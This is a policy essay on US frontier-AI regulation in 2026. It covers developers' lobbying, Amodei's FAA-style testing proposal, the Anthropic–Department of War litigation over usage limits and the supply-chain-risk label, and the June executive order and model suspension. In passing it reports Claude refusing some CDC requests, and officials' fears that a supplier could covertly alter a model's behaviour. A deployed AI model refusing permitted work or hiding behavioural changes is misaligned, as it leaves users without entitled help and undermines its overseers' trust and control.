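Many others asked for similar things. Just Security found that the submissions converged on infrastructure, federal override of state laws and export controls.

Both companies wanted an active government that would help with power lines, share secrets from its intelligence agencies, buy their products and ban the sale of the best chips to their Chinese competitors. Lehane even wanted Washington to coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's AI chips. OpenAI wanted light regulation only for developers, and this is where its use of "strategic" is most open to criticism. If rivalry with China justifies restricting where Nvidia may sell, it can hardly be a reason to have no binding rules on OpenAI.

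OpenAI did have a principled answer, since Lehane's list of democratic values included preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens. That is a good reason to keep officials from commanding a model, but it doesn't explain why testing should be optional.

### Anthropic's move towards binding law

When the administration published the Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed much of it but still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. Amodei took the same position in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagined a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, which he thought a national security adviser would call perhaps the most serious threat in a century. Yet he proposed light regulation, asking governments to intervene "as surgically as possible" and to begin by making developers disclose their risks and safety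 practices. Stronger laws could follow if the evidence supported them.

His reason was that lawmakers who write detailed rules too early tend to regulate the wrong things. He said Anthropic had found this with its own voluntary policies, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up nearly all the compliance work. This is a respectable argument for waiting, but it has to include some idea of what would justify writing detailed rules later.

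Amodei stopped supporting light regulation because of Mythos Preview. In June, after Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and can ground them. A qualified outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a release only because of those four risks, with protections against political favouritism.

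In January Amodei wanted companies to disclose information, and by June he wanted the state to share their power over release. This was a large change in the opposite direction from Altman's, though a smaller one, because Anthropic had said in 2025 that tests should become compulsory if the evidence warranted it.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage overriding some state laws because its wording was "not precise enough". Anthropic still wanted binding law in late 2026, but the draft suggests that it privately sought a narrower law than readers of the June essay would have expected.

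OpenAI's position is less clear. The Cairo Review reports that Lehane suggested in 2026 that the United States use its lead in AI to build a global oversight system like the IAEA, possibly with China as a member. His 2025 submission had put China among the countries that would be denied American AI entirely. But by 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign against domestic AI rules. Supporting a future international inspectorate is a small burden for a company compared with a domestic law that could delay its next product.

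### Aeroplanes at home, nuclear weapons abroad

In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs when he discusses rules for American companies. These are useful products that can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. When he turns to China, he likens AI to nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so", and says a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

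Comparing AI to nuclear weapons supports a different policy from comparing it to products that companies can sell after a safety inspection. Governments don't let private companies sell nuclear weapons, even if they pass one. Amodei partly addresses this by saying that the most powerful systems may one day look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules, but that policy should address the dangers emerging today. On exports, however, he argues for denying China chips now because of what AI may become later.

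Developers can fairly defend asking for strict export controls but light domestic regulation, because a government can tighten a safety law next year but cannot take back chips that a rival has already installed. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that the next several years were probably the critical ones. If he is right, delaying export controls would do more lasting harm than delaying domestic law. The nuclear comparison adds alarm to this argument but does not support it.

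Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects any comparison between AI chips and nuclear weapons. After Amodei likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, Huang called the analogy "lunacy", according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reported that at Stanford in May 2026 he called comparisons between his chips and atomic bombs "stupid". He said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics chips and that he recommends the chips to his family, but would not recommend an atomic bomb to them.

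Huang's position is the most consistent of the three. He treats AI as strategic mainly in the economic sense, as something the world should build on American hardware. Wheat and car factories also matter to a country's strength, but few people conclude that the state should run them. Calling AI strategic in this sense therefore doesn't support public authority over it.

But Huang's joke rebuts only the comparison with bombs. Governments also restrict exports of things unlike bombs, such as machine tools and night-vision equipment, because armies use them. He said the Chinese military would avoid American technology, yet Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry acquired servers containing Nvidia chips. He also earns money from every chip a government lets him sell. OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily make the same argument, since both have told the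 government in writing that AI bears directly on national security.

### Would rules lose the race?

Developers who accept that AI is strategic usually reply that regulation would give China the advantage. Lehane argued that every new state law would help China because American states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. At the 2025 hearing, Altman described the American lead as "not a huge amount of time".

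Cruz offered Europe as a warning. He said the European and American economies were almost the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50 per cent larger. EU firms receive 6 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, about a tenth of what American firms get. Regulation is only one possible cause of these gaps. By Cruz's own account, virtually all the extra American growth came from technology and shale drilling, and Europe's software rules cannot explain the part that came from shale.

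The effect of a rule also depends on what it slows down. If a developer with a six-month lead must wait 30 days for a test before releasing a model, it loses a sixth of its lead in the market. It may lose none of its lead in research, because it can keep working with the model internally during the test. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same hearing that the race would be won by the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts, since 78 per cent of people live outside the United States and China. If he is right, a month's delay matters, but that race is for market share, and a government might reasonably give up some of it to keep a dangerous model from criminals.

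The reply is stronger against rules on training, data or the construction of data centres, which could slow the research itself, than against disclosure requirements, where it is weak. California's transparency law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and American developers produced Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra later that year. China also regulates its companies. The Cairo Review lists model registration, cybersecurity reviews and data rules among the ways Beijing steers them.

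The race with China can even be an argument for stricter law. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the theft of a single frontier model could undermine export controls. A company that believes losing to China would be a catastrophe should therefore welcome mandatory security standards.

### Private companies that supply strategic goods

Developers can also point out that many strategic industries are in private hands. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), gives examples of private oversight. Underwriters Laboratories began certifying products in the 1890s, and its standards became close to compulsory once building codes, insurers and shops adopted them. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Private organisations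 also help to oversee stockbrokers, air safety and the electricity grid.

These precedents are good evidence that nationalisation is unnecessary, but they give little support to light regulation. Nuclear utilities inspect one another but also need a federal licence. Defence manufacturers need permission to sell abroad. Ferguson quotes Andy Hall on four conditions that make private oversight work: independent experts make the assessments, staying out has serious consequences, enough companies take part to prevent free-riding, and a regulator, insurer or court backs the experts' findings.

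American AI met perhaps one and a half of these conditions in late 2026. Independent experts did test models, and the leading companies cooperated with them. But a company that refused would have faced no obvious penalty under federal law, and no regulator backed the testers' conclusions. The companies set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, but it is not a regulator.

Amodei's FAA proposal would supply the missing parts, and it gives developers their best answer to the argument for public authority. The FAA can ground an aeroplane, but it doesn't own the airline, choose the passengers or order anyone to fly a bombing mission. A similar law for AI would give the government authority to regulate developers but not to command them. Amodei opposes that further power because he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he wants each to check the other.

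A developer that accepts rules like those for air safety has agreed that an agency may block its product, so this position does not support light regulation. Air safety law also works partly because no airliner decides the balance of power. If one company's model ever did, certifying it as safe would not settle who should direct its use.

### Is the danger talk marketing?

Some sceptics think the developers don't believe their own premise. In September 2026 Huang told an investors' conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Quartz called Amodei's January essay a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*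 reads his calls for transparency laws and export controls as a way to present Anthropic as the "honest broker" among technology companies.

If this is right, the warnings should come near product launches, cost the company little and fall apart when outsiders check them.

Anthropic published its findings about Mythos Preview as it introduced the model to selected partners, and OpenAI announced Astra's "Critical" rating in the month of its release. This timing is consistent with dishonesty, but an honest developer would do the same, since the natural time to test and describe a model is just before people start using it.

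Anthropic's precautions are harder to explain by commercial self-interest. The company kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and Amodei wrote in its January essay that filters against biological weapons made up close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some models. On $1 billion of annual running costs, a competitor without filters would save nearly $50 million. He feared that companies would drop the filters to save that money. But a restricted release can also be profitable. It makes a product look powerful and introduces it to large firms that can afford it, and a company short of chips may not be able to serve everyone anyway. Without Anthropic's internal forecasts, nobody can say whether holding Mythos back lost money overall.

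Valuations and contracts also don't settle whether AI developers profit from frightening the public. Anthropic announced valuations of $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Its sales were growing fast during that period, and it had not yet withheld Mythos, so withholding it can't explain the increase. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Google had emphasized AI's dangers far less than Anthropic had, but it got the same terms. Talk of national strength may have helped all four companies, but they don't seem to have needed to frighten the public to win the contracts.

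Outside checks are the best test because they don't depend on anyone's motives. Tests by AISI and CAISI showed that the advertised danger was real, although Epoch AI's doubts suggest that Anthropic may have oversold part of it. Predictions that AI will dominate the world's armies or kill everyone haven't been checked this way. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September with a warning that AI could soon destroy humanity, wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." His resignation is some evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his warning more likely to be correct.

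A subtler form of the charge is that large companies want licences because licences protect existing firms, which is why the R Street Institute opposes them. Amodei's threshold would exempt most start-ups, but it would apply to any that grew large enough to challenge Anthropic, and by then Anthropic would have years of practice with the tests. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by keeping the tests cheap and not letting established companies write them.

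Amodei also says that many people in the industry think AI needs "better marketing", meaning more cheerful executives. He rejects the idea and says that people are worried because the risks are real. Warnings would be an odd sales tactic if industry insiders think they put customers off.

### A government with the same contradiction

In January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, including its requirement to share safety-test results. His replacement order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In December 2025, he signed an order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. However, a president can't cancel a state law by order, and Lehane had already acknowledged that overriding state laws would need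 an act of Congress.

In recommendations sent to Congress on 20 March 2026, the White House asked lawmakers not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. It also asked them to stop states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that such work crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. The White House was using the strategic importance of AI to argue for taking authority away from the states, while opposing a new federal regulator.

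The Trump administration's other actions have been inconsistent. It approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, NDTV reports. That is an odd decision if AI decides national power. In May, Trump postponed the order on voluntary testing at the last moment. Politico attributed this to opposition from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Trump told reporters that he didn't want anything to "get in the way" of the lead over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June, and later that month his officials restricted Fable 5.

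Trump's statements that autumn were also hard to reconcile. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he set up the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

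Not all of this is contradictory, since a person can think that AI won't end humanity and still want protection against hackers. The administration has consistently opposed general rules, which would bind it as well as the companies. It has been much more willing to act against a particular company or model. Developers who lobbied against binding law may have expected to be left alone, but they got a government with few written rules and a good deal of discretion.

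### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides of the argument have funded political groups. Leading the Future, a political action committee that Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz support, argues that AI rules would "stifle innovation" and help China to gain superiority. By the beginning of June it had raised more than $125 million in a year, according to Ferguson, who cites the Financial Times. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals on testing and job losses. The two dollar figures don't measure the full gap in campaign spending, because the first is everything one group had raised and the second is a single donation.

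The public favoured regulation, though its supporters had less money than its opponents. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans thought AI needed regulation, and almost 80 per cent of Trump voters wanted more of it. By the time he wrote, state legislatures had received about 370 AI measures, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, that the safety groups had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It also thought AI was the deciding issue for few voters outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result is weak evidence that voters chose regulation. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

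## Who decides what the military may do with a model?

In 2026, the limits on military use of frontier models came mainly from contracts, because any new federal law on AI was months away at best when the Democrats won Congress. A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over one of these contracts led to two court rulings, a month apart, with opposite results under different laws.

### The contract and its two exclusions

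US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partner companies. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's security agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin lists these facts as undisputed in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

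The usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. Military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas explained that autonomous warfare could involve a model identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack are met and launching the strike.

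Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Better models might remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen his objection to surveillance, because they could combine more data about more people.

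### "Any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

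Under the phrase, the military must still obey the law, but the supplier can't add limits of its own, and the department's lawyers decide, at least at first, what the law allows. The dispute was therefore about lawful uses that Anthropic had excluded. US agencies have bought Americans' phone-location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could use such data to track millions of people. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

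The government later made two incidents part of its case. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second incident followed the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record described Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. But Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin noted that Michael had not identified any attempt by Anthropic to stop it.

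Michael had better evidence from a negotiating meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin rightly described this as an offer of flexibility, since the policy otherwise had no exceptions. But officials had good reason to reject an arrangement that might require a commander to phone a supplier during an operation.

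### Essential and dangerous at once

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and did not suggest that its models were insecure. The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

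Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier's products from certain government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, the Cold War law behind Biden's reporting rule, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin thought these positions were inconsistent, because Hegseth would be treating Claude as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential to it in the second.

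The two threats are better understood as ways to press Anthropic to accept the same contract term, because as remedies they conflict. One would force Claude into military systems and the other would remove it. A company could in principle be both essential and dangerous, since an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But an official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to compel the suspected saboteur to keep supplying the product.

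Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

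Taken literally, that ban would have stopped Amazon, which also works for the military, from renting servers to Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the government's actions. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

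The press then published an internal message in which Amodei had called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon contract "safety theater". He apologised for its tone in a public statement. In the same statement, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, until the department could switch suppliers.

### What could each side actually do?

Michael's four-page memo of 2 March contained the government's whole rationale for the designation at issue in California. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence that it could do neither, which the government did not rebut.

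Once Anthropic hands the model over to the department or one of its contractors, Anthropic can't see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change on its own, and any newer version is a separate model that the department and its cloud providers test before installing. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring tool can't block anything.

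Anthropic's two exclusions were therefore only promises in a contract, and the company could not directly check whether the department was keeping them.

Training limits what a model will do after delivery, because Claude can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic doing anything. Claude refused a request this way at the CDC, and the D.C. Circuit gave the incident considerable weight. But the CDC was not using Claude Gov, so the incident is weak evidence of how often the military's version would refuse.

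The government's account of the danger changed during the lawsuits. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers had told the court in the Northern District of California that access to deployed models was not the department's "true concern". The department now feared that Anthropic might hide an unwanted change in a future version.

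Judges in Washington had taken up this concern at a hearing on 19 May. Judge Katsas set aside the idea of a real-time kill switch and asked about the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

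No amount of testing can prove that a model will never misbehave, but this is true of every supplier's models. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. By the government's own account, Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in being less trustworthy. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the Washington court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

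### Two laws with different definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the newer of the two laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
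| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim decision | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by two votes to one |

After losing in California, the department itself told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions", as MLex (2026) reported.

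### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin found that § 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. An article in Lawfare supports this reading by noting that Congress passed the law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks.

Lin also found that officials had skipped the law's safeguards. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his notices did not discuss any. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Lin concluded that the reasons given for the designation appeared to be a pretext and that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious".

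She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting before the company had a chance to respond. Given that chance, Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it controlled deployed models.

Lin did not order anyone to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, still thought the ruling went too far. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which the ruling allows, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic was a potential saboteur.

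### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and dissent

Katsas, joined by Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. In their view, a supplier creates a risk if it might manipulate a product in a way that denies the user some function. Bot Mutiny reports that Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to alter a deployed model did not help its case, because the department would eventually need newer versions, and Anthropic would shape their behaviour through training.

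The majority also held that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. It rejected the due process claim because the need to act quickly justified giving notice afterwards. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March and, after Anthropic responded, refused on 3 June to reconsider.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and cover only intentional subversion and deceit. She did not think Congress had aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly reports that she placed Anthropic within the legal definition of a risk.

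Henderson's interpretation is more convincing than the majority's. Katsas has a point that soldiers are no better off if the software fails them for noble reasons, and officials do find it hard to judge a supplier's motives. But almost every software company decides what its product will refuse to do, and under the majority's reading, one that openly disables a dangerous feature could qualify as a national security risk. Henderson's reading leaves the government free to reject the product without treating its maker as a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law point the other way.

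### Punishment for speech, or for refusing a contract?

Both courts can be right about what a supply-chain risk is, because the statutes define it differently. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts are harder to reconcile on the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing a company for its opinions. Both had to consider whether officials would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused their terms without speaking publicly.

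Lin concluded that they would not have. The same limits had been in force for two years without causing any security concern. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers also said the department would fear secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by signing. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

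The timing partly supports both sides. Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, which favours the D.C. Circuit's view. But Amodei had already criticised some military uses of AI in his January essay and a New York Times interview. A disagreement over a defence contract also can't explain why Trump barred Claude from agencies that have nothing to do with war.

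The courts were also judging different measures. Lin considered Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and a designation, while the D.C. Circuit ruled on the exclusion under the 2018 law. The department might have excluded Anthropic from its own contracts even if the company had kept quiet, but it is hard to believe the wider measures would have followed.

At a hearing, Judge Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin thought the government clearly could not, because the First Amendment protects criticism of the government above almost everything else.

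### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

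The request was still pending in November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch.

The government had appealed Lin's March injunction in California, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny reports that WIRED expected years of appeals in both cases.

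For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling removes the legal basis for the wider boycott, so a defence contractor may still use Claude for other work, such as payroll. Some contractors may decide that using Claude isn't worth the trouble. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

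### The NSA kept using Anthropic's models

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. MeriTalk reported that the court did not want to interfere in how the Department of War obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Yet by mid-April the NSA, which is part of the department, had reportedly begun deploying Mythos. The White House budget office was also preparing rules to let other agencies use the model, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials.

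The NSA was not necessarily breaking the rules, because the department's removal order gave its offices until the beginning of September. But installing a new model is hard to reconcile with phasing out its supplier. The federal court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Most likely, officials valued Mythos's hacking ability and did not really expect sabotage.

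Anthropic's military policy already allowed offensive cyber operations, so the company could support the NSA's reported work on Chinese networks without giving up either of its exclusions. The ban on mass surveillance still matters a great deal at the NSA, because the agency has collected Americans' phone records in the past.

### What did other developers accept?

At the February meeting, Hegseth said that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the contract allows all lawful purposes but also refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff involved. After criticism, it added a clause in early March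 against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI accepted the department's wording but kept more technical control than Anthropic had. A company that runs its own safeguards on a cloud service can block requests, while Anthropic could neither see nor stop them. If OpenAI described its terms accurately, Michael's original fear of a supplier interfering during an operation applied more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. This makes the designation even harder to explain by technical risk alone.

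Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, and Google reportedly agreed to "any lawful government purpose" in April. According to press reports, Google's contract states that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Some employees of OpenAI and Google objected to the government's treatment of Anthropic and filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit.

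### What the courts did not decide

Under both rulings, the department may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. If the D.C. Circuit's decision survives, the department can also bar its contractors from using that company's products on department work. That gives officials leverage in negotiations, because a developer that refuses one term could lose much more than one contract. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will face the same choice.

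Neither court decided whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to remove its limits, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it. Such a use of the law would be unusual. The department already had copies of Claude, and only a contract clause prevented the two excluded uses. But to remove refusals built into the model, the government might have to order Anthropic to train a new one. A court would then have to decide whether a law for obtaining goods and services can make a company build a product it considers unsafe.

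The judges also did not settle whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, or whether surveillance law should change now that a model can analyse data on millions of people. Congress could ban the two uses that Anthropic refused, and the ban would apply to every supplier's models and to any the government built itself. The contracts would still allow "any lawful use", but that would no longer include those two uses.

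## Who decides when a model may be released?

The Pentagon's contracts bind only their signatories, so they don't govern when a developer may release a new model to everyone else. Until June 2026, no federal rule covered that decision either. President Trump's executive order of 2 June left the decision with the developer. Ten days later, his officials used a different law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

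### The order of 2 June

The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for developers whose models pass a threshold. The text that the White House published assigns the decisions as follows:

| Step | Who decides | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold and naming a model a covered frontier model | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | No |
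| Giving the government early access for up to 30 days | The developer | Yes |
| Choosing the "trusted partners" that get the model next | The developer and the government together | Yes |
| Releasing the model to the public | The developer | The order gives officials no veto |

Critics focused on the NSA's role. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think-tank, objected to "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The NSA can't test an unreleased model that its developer keeps to itself, so it needs the developer's cooperation to label a model before release. A label applied after release comes too late for the early-access period. The label therefore matters less than it seems to, unless officials use it to justify action under some other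 law.

The 30 days come before the planned release to trusted partners, and the public release may come weeks after that. The partners are meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. This partly addresses the complaint that restricted releases favour large firms.

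Section 3(c) rules out a mandatory licence but does not protect developers from powers that agencies already hold, such as the Commerce Department's control over exports. In May, Commerce had been at odds with the spy agencies over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order favoured the NSA and left Commerce with a consulting role, but Commerce kept its export powers.

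The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump had called off the May signing hours before the ceremony over concern that even a voluntary review could make the country lose its lead over China. Section 3(c) seems intended to reassure people who expected the review to become a licensing requirement.

What else changed is less clear. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that the original draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. The 90-day figure may come from an earlier draft.

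### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, US officials, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

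On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Americans could still legally use both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

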